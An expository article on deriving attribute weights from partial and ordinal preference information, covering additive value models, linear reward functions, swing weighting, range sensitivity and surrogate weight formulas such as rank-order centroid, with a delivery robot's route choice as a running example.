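# Reasoning from partial and ordinal information about attribute weights

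## Attribute weights and the partial answers people can give

Multi-attribute decision making is the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, which decision analysts call attributes. Job offers, for example, differ in salary, commute and colleagues. To compare the options overall, analysts need to know how much each attribute counts, and they express this as a number called the attribute's weight. Researchers in robotics and machine learning face the same problem but call the attributes features. The weights define a reward function, the formula a robot or program uses to score possible behaviours.

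Weights are hard to obtain because most people can say that noise counts against an apartment, or that safety matters more to them than speed, but not whether safety matters one and a half times as much or four times as much. Such statements are partial information about the weights, and those that give only an order are ordinal information. Since the early 1980s, decision analysts have worked out what follows from such statements, and reward learning researchers have more recently taken up similar questions.

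### The additive value model

The usual way to combine attributes is to add them up:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Here a is an option and vᵢ(a) is its score on attribute i, from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. The weight wᵢ is therefore the amount that moving from worst to best adds to total value, so a weight means little unless one knows the range between them. Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Preference Programming*, use this form as the common basis for a family of methods. They allow the scores to follow a curve, so that the first metre of extra distance from a hazard can be worth more than the tenth. The simplest scores follow a straight line. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, gives the formulas for these as (x − min)/(max − min) for attributes people want more of and (max − x)/(max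 − min) for those they want less of, such as cost.

Adding up weighted scores is valid only under certain conditions. According to Punkka (2012), *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis*, the most notable are mutual preference independence and a similar condition on differences in strength of preference. Mutual preference independence roughly means that the way a person trades speed against energy does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Someone who cares about a smooth ride only when the robot passes close to a pedestrian breaks this condition, and no choice of weights will describe that person's preferences properly. The weighted sum is nevertheless among the most widely adopted models because it is intuitive and easy to compute, according to Hocine (2026), *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness*.

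Suppose a delivery robot can take one of four routes through a building. Its operator cares about clearance from people, speed, energy saved and smoothness, in that order of importance. Each attribute is scored from 0 to 1 over all the routes the robot might ever take, so none of these four has to score 0 or 1 on any attribute. The last two columns give the total value V under two weight vectors that are both consistent with the operator's order.

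| Route | Clearance | Speed | Energy saved | Smoothness | V with weights (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05) | V with weights (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.515 |

Route A keeps well away from people but is poor on everything else, while B is decent throughout. Subtracting one total from the other gives V(A) − V(B) = 0.4w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.4w₃ − 0.2w₄, so A wins exactly when w₁ is greater than w₂ + w₃ + ½w₄. This means clearance needs about half of the total weight. The operator's ranking puts clearance first, but its weight could then be 55 per cent or 35 per cent, so the ranking does not decide between A and B. B beats route D on all four attributes, so no set of non-negative weights can make D the best.

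### Linear rewards and their arbitrary scale

In reward learning the same sum appears as R = w·φ, where φ is the vector of features and w the vector of weights. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, score an autonomous car's driving on seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) applies the form to a robot's whole path, much as in the delivery example. When a behaviour unfolds over time, its features add up along the way. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, sum each feature over all the states a robot arm passes through and then apply the weights to the totals. A linear reward can still reflect a curve or a threshold, because a designer can build either into the feature itself. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward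 Functions*, repeat this argument from the early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour.

Unlike the weights in the additive value model, these weights may be negative. A designer who feeds the robot raw measurements (metres to the nearest person, seconds of travel, joules drawn, jerkiness of motion) should expect one positive weight and three negative ones. If the signs are known, the designer can make all the weights non-negative by replacing each undesirable feature with its negative or with its distance from the worst level. Shi and Knox explicitly assume that the designer has already defined each feature so that more is better, and their procedure therefore starts from a box in which every weight lies between 0 and 1. For a designer who has not done this, they prescribe a box from −1 to 1.

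A reward also has no natural unit. Multiplying every weight by ten makes every total ten times larger but doesn't change which route is best or how any two routes compare. Only the direction of w matters for these comparisons, so researchers choose its length by convention. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) mentions two established choices from work on imitating an expert. Syed and Schapire used the simplex, on which the weights are non-negative and sum to one; Abbeel and Ng used a ball, inside which the squares of the weights sum to at most one. Shi and Knox put the weights on the surface of the ball. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) points out that the simplex also has the advantage of excluding the reward that is zero everywhere, which would otherwise fit any behaviour. A solid ball includes the zero reward, and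 it limits the length of w without fixing it.

The scale of a reward is not always arbitrary, because people's errors can reveal it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that error-free comparisons between behaviours stay the same under any positive rescaling of the reward. But real people make errors, and in a common model (Boltzmann noise), errors are more likely when two options are close in value. The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in reward and β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, the person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88 per cent. Someone who knew β and saw enough repeated choices could therefore infer the scale. They would need to know β because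 β and the scale enter the formula only as a product. Skalse and colleagues stress that the inference also depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Normalisation causes a subtler difficulty when the weights are incomplete. According to *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, a fully specified value function gives the same recommendations however the analyst normalises it, but many popular decision rules for incomplete preferences do not. For example, route A leads route B by 0.05 under the first weight vector, and B leads A by 0.09 under the second. A rule that compares 0.05 with 0.09 treats two different value functions as though they shared a unit, but the analyst supplied that unit, not the operator. Punkka shows that changing the normalisation can reverse the order in which such rules place two options.

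### The kinds of partial answer

Each kind of partial answer constrains the weights. Salo and Hämäläinen reproduce a standard list, covering rankings, intervals and ratios. Research on reward learning also uses answers about whether a weight is positive or negative and whether an attribute is irrelevant.

| Kind of answer | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | "More clearance is good"; "more jerkiness is bad" | wᵢ ≥ 0; wᵢ ≤ 0 |
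| Full ranking | "Clearance, then speed, then energy, then smoothness" | w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ |
| Partial ranking | "Speed matters more than smoothness" | w₂ ≥ w₄ |
| Most important | "Clearance matters most" | w₁ ≥ wⱼ for every j |
| Bounds on a weight | "Clearance is 40 to 60 per cent of it" | 0.4 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.6 |
| Bounds on a ratio | "Speed matters at least half as much as clearance, and at most twice as much" | ½w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁ |
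| Irrelevance | "Ignore the colour of the floor" | wᵢ = 0 |

The weight set contains all the weight vectors that satisfy everything a person has said. If the person has ranked all the attributes, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, this set is called the ranked weight set. A person can also give a strict ranking, which sets a minimum gap between weights, such as w₁ ≥ w₂ + 0.02. They may also rank the gaps themselves, for instance by stating that the difference in weight between clearance and speed is at least as large as the difference between energy and smoothness (w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₃ − w₄).

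Every constraint in the table is linear, so the set of allowed weights has flat sides and no dents. Such a set is easy to search because the extreme value of any weighted sum lies at one of its corners. Some natural statements don't produce a set like this. Salo and Hämäläinen describe a method that accepts "the most important attribute is either cost or quality", and the robot equivalent is that either clearance or speed comes first. The weights (0.45, 0.05, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.40, 0.10) both satisfy this, but their average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10), puts energy first and violates it. An analyst therefore has to divide the set into pieces and examine them one by one or, as Punkka does, add yes-or-no variables to the optimisation. Rankings of features with unknown signs cause the same problem. "Matters more" then compares sizes regardless of sign, |w₁| ≥ |w₂|, and this becomes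 linear only once the person has also given the signs.

Some answers also depend on how the weights are scaled. Signs, rankings, ratios and irrelevance are unaffected by rescaling all the weights; doubling them, for example, preserves w₁ ≥ w₂. Bounds on a single weight and minimum gaps do depend on the scale. "At most 0.4" refers to a share of the total when the weights sum to one, but not when they lie on the surface of a ball, so an analyst has to convert the answer before moving it from one setting to the other.

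A feature's irrelevance can also be uncertain. Merker and colleagues have a language model read the task description and estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. They then give the feature's weight a bell-shaped distribution around zero, which is narrower when the feature is more likely to be irrelevant. A wrong guess does less harm than it would with wᵢ = 0, because later evidence can still move the weight away from zero.

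### Why people find such answers easier

The case for accepting partial answers is that people may be unable or unwilling to give exact weights. Roszkowska argues that decision makers, including experts, are usually more confident about the order of the criteria than about their weights, and that they can rank criteria under time pressure or with limited knowledge. Ranking is especially useful for groups, because members who would never agree on weights of 0.45 and 0.38 may still agree on which attribute comes first. Punkka collects similar findings from earlier work. Larichev, and separately Edwards and Barron, held that forcing people to give numbers makes an analysis less reliable, and a review by Moshkovich and colleagues concluded that ordinal answers are simpler and probably closer to what people prefer.

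Roszkowska, citing Barron and Barrett, notes another weakness of exact weights: they vary with the method used to elicit them, and nobody can check which method is right because the true weights are unknown. This also makes it difficult to prove that rankings are more accurate, though there is stronger evidence that they are easier to give and to agree on.

In a robotics study, Basu and colleagues asked people which of two driving styles they preferred and which feature was most responsible for the preference. In a small pilot, the fitted reliability of the preferences (the β of the noise model) was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. Participants rated their agreement that the extra question had helped them compare at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Basu and colleagues suggest that part of the gap in reliability may have arisen because their algorithm chose pairs of trajectories that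 differed in only a few features, making them easier to tell apart.

Ordinal answers are easy to give, but Punkka notes that they may need to be supplemented with numbers to distinguish between the options. Routes A and B are an example.

### Three uses of a partial answer

An analyst who has the operator's ranking can do three things with it. The most direct is to use a formula to turn it into one weight vector, then treat those numbers, known as surrogate weights, as if the operator had stated them. Salo and Hämäläinen object that exact weights no longer reflect how incomplete the original answer was. The robot will take A if the formula gives clearance a weight of 55 per cent, and may well take B if it gives 35 per cent, although the operator's ranking is the same in both cases.

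The analyst can instead keep the whole weight set and draw only the conclusions that hold for all the weights in it. One such conclusion is that an option dominates another, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. This approach assumes nothing beyond what the operator said, but it may not produce a decision, and here it rules out neither A nor B.

The remaining possibility is to put a probability distribution over the weights. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes a method from decision analysis that draws many weight vectors at random and records how often each option takes each rank. Reward learning does something similar when it treats the distribution as a prior and updates it with people's choices. For the robot, the output would be a probability that A is better than B, based partly on the ranking and partly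 on a distribution that the operator never chose.

Whichever way the analyst uses the ranking, we have to ask how much of the result comes from the operator's answer and how much from the method. For the four routes, knowing that more is better on every attribute is enough to rule out D. The choice between A and B depends on whether w₁ exceeds w₂ + w₃ + ½w₄, and the operator has not yet said anything about that.

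## Asking about importance so that the answer constrains the weights

The inequality w₁ ≥ w₂ means that the swing in clearance from its worst level to its best adds at least as much value as the corresponding swing in speed. If an operator says that clearance matters more than speed without having particular levels in mind, the statement doesn't settle which weight is larger. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the underlying mathematics assess weights from importance alone. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who called this neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake".

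### How the range enters the weight

Suppose the operator cares only about clearance and travel time, and would accept up to 45 extra seconds for each extra metre of clearance. Across the robot's possible routes, clearance runs from 0.5 to 2.5 metres and travel time from 40 to 100 seconds. The full swing in clearance is 2 metres, which is worth 90 seconds to the operator, and the full swing in time is 60 seconds. Dividing 90 and 60 by their total of 150 gives weights of 0.6 for clearance and 0.4 for travel time, so clearance ranks first.

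Now some corridors close. The remaining routes offer between 1 and 2 metres of clearance and the same spread of times as before. The swing in clearance is now worth 45 seconds, so the weights become 0.43 for clearance and 0.57 for speed. Speed now has the larger weight, although the operator would still give up the same 45 seconds for a metre of clearance.

An analyst who keeps the old ranking can pick the wrong route. Suppose a slow route has 2 metres of clearance and takes 100 seconds, while a quick one has 1 metre and takes 40 seconds. The slow route has the best clearance and the worst time, so its total value is w₁, and the quick route's is w₂. The operator prefers the quick route because an extra metre of clearance isn't worth another 60 seconds. But the old weights give the slow route a value of 0.6 and the quick route 0.4.

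Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the range of attribute i changes by a factor Tᵢ, and the analyst stretches its scores to run from 0 to 1 again, the new weights are

wᵢ′ = Tᵢwᵢ / (T₁w₁ + T₂w₂ + … + Tₙwₙ).

Halving a range therefore halves the weight before rescaling. Rescaling the weights to sum to one then raised clearance from 0.3 to 0.43, but its ratio to speed still halved, from 1.5 to 0.75. If the scores follow a curve, T is the share of the old difference in value that the new range covers, which may differ from the share of the old range in metres.

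The four routes from the earlier table carry the same risk. Their speed scores run from 0.3 to 0.7 and their energy scores from 0.2 to 0.7. An analyst who rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight on speed by 0.4 and the weight on energy by 0.5. The operator put speed ahead of energy, but the new weights keep that order only if the original w₂ was at least 1.25 times the original w₃.

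In reward learning, the trouble usually comes from units. The operator's reward is 45 × metres − 1 × seconds. With clearance in centimetres it becomes 0.45 × centimetres − 1 × seconds, and with time in minutes it becomes 45 × metres − 60 × minutes. All three give every route the same total, so the robot behaves identically, but clearance has the larger coefficient only in the first. Asking which coefficient is larger is therefore pointless until the designer has fixed the units. To use a ranking of swings, the designer multiplies each coefficient by the range of its feature and compares the products. Here that means |c₁| × 2 metres ≥ |c₂| × 60 seconds, or 90 ≥ 60. Dividing every feature by its range beforehand has the same effect, but a designer who later recomputes the ranges from new data has to convert the old ranking too.

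### Whether people take the range into account

These problems would matter little if people adjusted their answers to the attributes' ranges. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether they do, using SMART, a rating method in which the least important attribute gets 10 points and the others get multiples of that. Twenty students (excluding four who did not follow the instructions) weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, then did so again after the range of one attribute had grown or shrunk. For instance, break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. Although the instructions told the students to consider ranges, their weights moved in the right direction in only 19 of 40 cases, and only one answer was correct. The required changes were small, so some of the errors may be random variation between the two answers.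 The students' weights favoured a different option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the change in range hard to miss. They told 34 students that gas mileage was twice as important as a car's weight for a set of three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, then doubled the mileage of every car. This doubled the range, so the ratio of importance should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Twenty-four students said that nothing should change, and five gave the correct answer. A second group read a version stating that the numbers should change; 14 of them changed the ratio in the wrong direction and 7 in the right one.

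Those 14 may not all have been confused. Driving 100 miles takes 10 gallons at 10 miles per gallon and 3.3 at 30, a difference of 6.7 gallons, while the difference between 20 and 60 is 3.3 gallons. Anyone thinking about fuel bills would conclude that the range had halved. The scores in the experiment (0, 50 and 100) implied that value rises in a straight line with mileage, which rules out this reading, but a student could easily have missed that.

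Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjust their weights too little to attribute ranges. The bias was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people judged the ratios directly. They measured the bias with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if people don't adjust their weights at all and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A later study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean.

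Beattie and Baron's experiments are weaker evidence of failure than Monat's list suggests. Monat includes them because attribute weights did not respond to the range in five cases out of six. According to Baron, however, the experiments inferred trade-offs from ratings of whole options, such as how much money makes up for an hour of travel. Such a trade-off, in dollars per hour, should stay the same when the range changes, and only the weight on a swing across the full range should change.

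### Asking about swings

The usual remedy is to state each attribute's range in the question. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) does this with SMARTER, a version of SMART that needs only a ranking of swings. The procedure for the robot is as follows.

1. Write down the worst and best level of each attribute: 0.5 and 2.5 metres of clearance, 100 and 40 seconds of travel, 30 and 10 kilojoules of energy, 8 and 0 sudden stops.
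2. Describe an imaginary route with the worst level of everything: half a metre from people, 100 seconds, 30 kilojoules, 8 stops.
3. Ask the operator which one attribute they would raise to its best level if they could raise only one.
4. Set that attribute aside and repeat the question for the others until only one is left.

The imaginary route has a total value of zero, and raising attribute i to its best level adds wᵢ. If an operator picks clearance first, then its weight, w₁, must be at least as large as every other weight. Ranking four attributes takes three picks. An analyst who wants numbers can then give the first swing 100 points and ask how large each of the others is by comparison, as Monat did. In SMARTER, the operator gives only the order, and a formula converts it into weights.

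Questions about weights don't have to use the word "importance". Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested dropping it because people seem to treat an attribute's importance as staying the same from one situation to the next. For example, people naturally say "Money is always the most important consideration" without mentioning an amount of money.

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) measured how much swing questions help. People weighed a starting salary of $25,000 to $35,000 against vacation time, which ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in the other. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly and 0.62 when they compared swings, so swing questions removed a little over half of the error left by direct questions. The index was slightly higher, between 0.63 and 0.78, for trade-off questions,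 in which people change a level of one attribute until the two swings are equally valuable. But trade-off questions also gave extra weight to the most important attribute, a bias that Fischer did not find with the other two methods.

A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same pattern. Direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights by comparing attributes in pairs, were significantly less sensitive to range than swings and trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people notice the range more when the task makes them compare differences in value across attributes.

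These figures describe numerical weights, and under-adjustment is less likely to make a ranking wrong. In the corridor example, clearance should fall from 90 seconds' worth to 45. An operator who adjusts only half as much as needed stops at 67.5, which is still above the 60 for travel time, so the ranking is wrong. If the corridors had left a range of only half a metre, clearance should fall to 22.5. Half of that adjustment gives about 56, which is below 60, so the ranking is right. Small changes in range rarely alter the true order, and after large changes the ranking can be right even with considerable under-adjustment, so errors in ranking arise mainly when swings are close in value.

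Even explicit comparisons of swings remain somewhat unstable. Baron asked 53 people to compare a difference in price with a difference in travel time. Their answers implied that an hour was worth, on average, $15.54 when they compared $10 off a CD player with an hour of travel, $24.06 when they compared $20 with half an hour, and $25.83 when they compared $30 off a television with an hour. An hour should be worth the same in all three comparisons. Baron attributes part of the discrepancy to a habit of judging a saving as a proportion of the price. An operator could likewise see ten seconds as a large saving on a short trip but a small one on a long trip.

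Monat concludes instead from the evidence that the analyst should adjust the scale if people won't adjust their weights. To set what Monat calls a global scale, buyers name a price they would consider terrible and one they would consider excellent, say $20,000 and $12,000, and the scores run between them. The importance they give to price then refers to a range they already had in mind. Monat illustrates this with three cars priced within $200 of each other and a buyer who puts 70 per cent of the weight on price. If the scores run only from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive, and the buyer doesn't adjust the weights, the cheapest car beats the best one by 7.0 to 3.0. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, after an adjustment with an index of 0.62. On the global scale, the best car wins by 6.07 to 3.90.

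In a trial with 42 people, global scales with importance weights led everyone to the car that Monat considered best, and swing weights led 41 people there. The methods differed more on the other two cars. Six people ranked the third above the second after using swing weights, and nobody did with global scales. Monat treats those six as mistaken, but a buyer could reasonably prefer either car, since the third was $100 cheaper and the second was better only by one mile per gallon and one point for style. Monat also chose these cases because swing weights were likely to perform poorly on them. The stronger argument for global scales is that two thirds of the participants preferred them.

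The two approaches are nearly the same for the robot, because its ranges already cover every route it might take. The analyst still has to tell the operator what those ranges are.

### Ties, gaps and "don't know"

Real answers are messier than a strict order, and the analyst has to write them down without adding anything.

| Answer | What to record |
|---|---|
| "Speed and energy matter equally" | w₂ = w₃ |
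| "I can't say which of speed and energy matters more" | no constraint between w₂ and w₃ |
| "Clearance first, smoothness last, the other two somewhere between" | w₁ ≥ w₂, w₁ ≥ w₃, w₂ ≥ w₄, w₃ ≥ w₄ |
| "Clearance is much more important than speed, speed slightly more than energy, energy clearly more than smoothness" | w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₃ − w₄ ≥ w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0 |

A tie between speed and energy excludes every weight vector in which their weights differ, while "I can't say" excludes none. Many people will put two attributes side by side in a ranking in either case, so the analyst should ask which they mean.

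The graded words in the last row come from Danielson and Ekenberg's *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (2016). They argue that people often know something about how much more important one attribute is than another, and lose confidence in the result when the method ignores this knowledge. Their scale has four grades: equally, slightly more, clearly more and much more important, which they count as 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. The operator's answer places clearance at position 1, speed at 4, energy at 5 and smoothness at 7, and a formula can turn these positions into weights. The inequalities in the table assume less than these step counts do, only that a "much" gap is at least as large as a "clearly" gap, and a "clearly" gap at least as large as a "slightly" gap. Like the plain ranking, they are not enough to choose between routes A and B.

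Danielson and Ekenberg also describe a card version, due to Simos. People lay out one coloured card per attribute from least to most important, putting equally important attributes together. Placing one blank card between neighbours doubles the gap, and two triple it. Decision makers have received the method well, but the weights can shift in odd ways when someone regroups the cards. In a revised version, people therefore also state how many times more important the top attribute is than the bottom one. With both the graded words and the cards, people still judge importance, so the problem of ranges remains. Writing the swing on each card ("clearance, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres") would fix that.

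### Checking the answers against each other

Some weight vector always fits a ranking from the swing procedure, so the ranking is always consistent. A consistency check therefore cannot reveal that an operator ranked the attributes with the wrong ranges in mind. Contradictions can appear when the analyst combines different kinds of answer, so a few questions of another kind are worth asking.

Testing whether answers are consistent takes one linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2002), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, start from a set of consistent answers and a new answer of the form a·w ≥ b. They maximise a·w over the weights that the earlier answers allow. If the maximum is below b, the new answer contradicts the earlier ones. To test a whole batch at once, the analyst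 can relax every inequality to a·w ≥ b − s and find the smallest s ≥ 0 that leaves a solution. The batch is consistent exactly when that s is zero.

Suppose the operator has given the full ranking and added that energy matters at least 60 per cent as much as clearance (w₃ ≥ 0.6w₁). The analyst then shows them routes A and B, and they choose A. Choosing A requires 0.4w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.4w₃ − 0.2w₄ ≥ 0. Under the earlier answers, the left side is at most −0.036, at weights of about (0.455, 0.273, 0.273, 0), so the choice of A contradicts those answers.

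The solution also indicates what to ask next. Two of the operator's statements hold with equality at that point, "speed ahead of energy" and "energy at least 60 per cent of clearance", and withdrawing either one allows weights consistent with the choice of A. The requirement that smoothness have a non-negative weight also holds with equality, but the operator is unlikely to prefer a jerky ride. Lowering the 60 per cent to 50 leaves a single weight vector, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), under which A and B tie. The operator may instead withdraw the choice of A. The analyst should also ask why they chose it, because the reason may be something outside the four attributes, or the attributes they named may not have driven the choice.

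Sometimes withdrawing one old answer isn't enough. Mousseau and colleagues then remove, one at a time, the constraints that hold with equality, solve again, and move on to pairs and larger sets. In their example, the new answer needs a value of 55 and the old ones allow at most 52.9. Dropping one constraint raises that maximum only to 54.3, and the smallest repair that keeps the new answer drops two. They also list larger repairs, because the person who gave the answers chooses among them and may prefer to give up two tentative statements rather than one they are sure of. In a follow-up paper, *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (2004), Mousseau, Dias and Figueira consider relaxing constraints and attaching levels of confidence to the answers.

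Salo and Hämäläinen point out that repairs of this kind can undermine trust in the analysis, since finding an error in one answer doesn't show that the others are sound. They describe an alternative in which, before each question, the analyst computes which answers would still be consistent and shows them to the person. For example, before showing the two routes, the analyst could tell the operator that their answers already rule out A. This prevents contradictions but also discourages the operator from giving the answer that would have exposed a mistake.

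Baron's experiments suggest that people revise willingly when they see a conflict. In one, 58 people judged how bad various health conditions were relative to each other, in sets of three comparisons where the third should equal the product of the other two. On a logarithmic scale, the average inconsistency of their direct judgments was 0.35 at first. It fell to 0.21 when they answered again with the three questions side by side, and to 0.14 when they also saw numbers that would fit together, which they were free to ignore. Some people may have just copied those numbers, so the last improvement is weak evidence that the revised answers were closer to what people valued. An analyst who doesn't want to force a revision can keep the conflicting answers and treat each as possibly mistaken, which requires a probability distribution over the weights.

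## Turning a ranking into one set of weights

Once an operator has ranked the attributes, the quickest way to a decision is a formula that converts the ranks into numbers, called surrogate weights. Voting systems and sports competitions have the same problem, because first place should earn more points than second but a ranking doesn't determine how many more. *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* (Llamazares, 2024) lists seven families of these formulas. Whether the robot should take route A or route B depends on which one is used.

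### The centre of the ranked weight set

With four attributes, the ranked weight set is a solid with four corners:

1. (1, 0, 0, 0), where clearance has all the weight
2. (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where clearance and speed have half each
3. (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), where only smoothness has no weight
4. (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), where all four weights are equal

At corner k, the first k attributes share the weight equally and the rest get nothing. Every other vector in the set is a mixture of these corners. The proportion of corner k in the mixture is tₖ = k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), which is k times the gap between the kth weight and the next, with the weight after the last one counted as zero. The proportions are never negative because the weights never increase down the ranking, and they sum to one because the weights do. For example, (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05) has gaps of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so it is 30 per cent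 the first corner, 20 per cent the second, 30 per cent the third and 20 per cent the fourth.

The rank-order centroid (ROC) is the average of the corners. Attribute i has no weight in the corners before the i-th, and a weight of 1/j in corner j from there on, so

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

For the robot, this gives clearance a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521, speed 0.271, energy 0.146 and smoothness 0.063. Most authors credit the formula to a 1992 paper by Barron, though Roszkowska also cites Solymosi and Dombi, who published it in the 1980s.

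### Why ROC maximises expected value

The average of the corners is also the average of the whole set if every weight vector in it is equally likely. The proportions tₖ are a linear function of the weights, so a uniform distribution over the weights is also uniform over the proportions. By symmetry, each proportion then averages 1/n.

This leads to a property that descriptions of ROC often leave out. Since total value is a weighted sum, the expected value of option a is

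E[V(a)] = E[w₁]v₁(a) + E[w₂]v₂(a) + … + E[wₙ]vₙ(a).

If all the weights in the set are equally likely, the averages E[wᵢ] are the ROC weights, so an option's ROC score is its expected value. Choosing the option with the highest ROC score then maximises expected value for any set of options. It also minimises the expected loss relative to the option that the true weights would pick, because the expected value of that ideal choice does not depend on what the analyst chooses. For the robot, A scores 0.650 and B scores 0.621, so the robot should take A.

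The option with the highest expected value may not be the one most likely to be best. If A's smoothness score were 0 instead of 0.3, B would be better for 52 per cent of the weight set, but A would still have the higher expected value, 0.631 to 0.621, because its average lead where it is better is larger than B's.

Llamazares reports Kunsch and Ishizaka's related result that, of all weight vectors, the centroid produces totals with the smallest average squared distance from the true totals. This follows because a mean minimises average squared error. Roszkowska incorrectly describes ROC as minimising the maximum error of each weight. With four attributes, w₁ can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1. An estimate of 0.625 is never wrong by more than 0.375, whereas the ROC estimate of 0.521 can be wrong by 0.479.

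### Rank-sum weights and how people rate

The rank-sum formula is older and simpler. It gives the attributes n, n − 1, …, 1 points in order of rank and divides by the total, so that wᵢ = 2(n + 1 − i)/(n(n + 1)). Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, already called it the standard technique, though later authors usually cite a 1981 paper by Stillwell, Seaver and Edwards. For four attributes the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With these weights, route A scores 0.56 and route B scores 0.62, so the robot switches to B even though the ranking is the same.

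The proof that ROC maximises expected value does not rule out rank-sum, because it assumes that all weight vectors in the set are equally likely, and there are other ways to treat unknown weights evenly. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, describes the centroid as a neutral compromise. Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight Approximations in Multi-attribute Decision Models*, show that it corresponds to point allocation, in which a person divides 100 points among the attributes. If every division is equally likely, the shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at random into n pieces, and the ROC weights are the average lengths of the longest piece, the second longest and so on.

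In direct rating, by contrast, a person gives the most important swing 100 points and rates each of the others between 0 and 100. The analyst divides each rating by the total. Roberts and Goodwin assume that these ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, and they call the average of the resulting weights rank-order distribution (ROD) weights. With two attributes, let u be the second rating as a fraction of the first. The top weight is 1/(1 + u), and its average over all u from 0 to 1 is ln 2, or about 0.693, compared with 0.75 under ROC. With four attributes, the ROD weights are 0.418, 0.299, 0.191 and 0.092, so B scores 0.621 and A scores 0.573. The algebra gets longer with each added attribute, so Roberts and Goodwin print a table for up to ten.

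ROD weights are close to rank-sum weights, and Roberts and Goodwin found that they get closer as the number of attributes grows. They are close because both can be derived from the same ratings: rank-sum averages the ratings and then divides by the total, while ROD divides each set of ratings by its total and then averages. With four attributes and the top rating set to 1, the other three ratings average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and dividing the four averages by their sum gives the rank-sum weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With many attributes, the total varies less relative to its size, so the order of the two steps matters less.

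Rank-sum therefore also maximises expected value if the ratings are evenly spread and the analyst measures value in units of the top attribute's full swing, instead of making the weights sum to one. The proof for ROC is correct, but it assumes, without establishing, that people's weights are spread evenly over the ranked weight set. Roberts and Goodwin know of no evidence that weights follow a uniform distribution; they adopt one for lack of other information. They cite an experiment by Doyle, Green and Bottomley in which point allocation and direct rating produced different profiles of weights, so the rating method matters in practice as well as in theory.

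Roberts and Goodwin also cite Belton and Stewart's objection that ROC weights are too extreme. For four attributes, the top ROC weight is 8.3 times the bottom one, compared with 4.5 times for ROD and 4 times for rank-sum. Belton and Stewart argue that a ratio above 5 usually means the least important attribute hardly affects the decision, so an analyst would probably have dropped it from the model. An operator who listed smoothness presumably thinks it matters more than that.

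### Other formulas

Equal weights ignore the ranking. In the 1970s several studies found that they predicted outcomes almost as well as carefully fitted weights, and Stillwell and Edwards wrote their report partly to explain why this doesn't carry over to decisions. Equal weights work well when the attributes tend to rise and fall together. In a decision, though, nobody would choose a dominated option, and among the remaining options, an option that is better on one attribute is usually worse on another.

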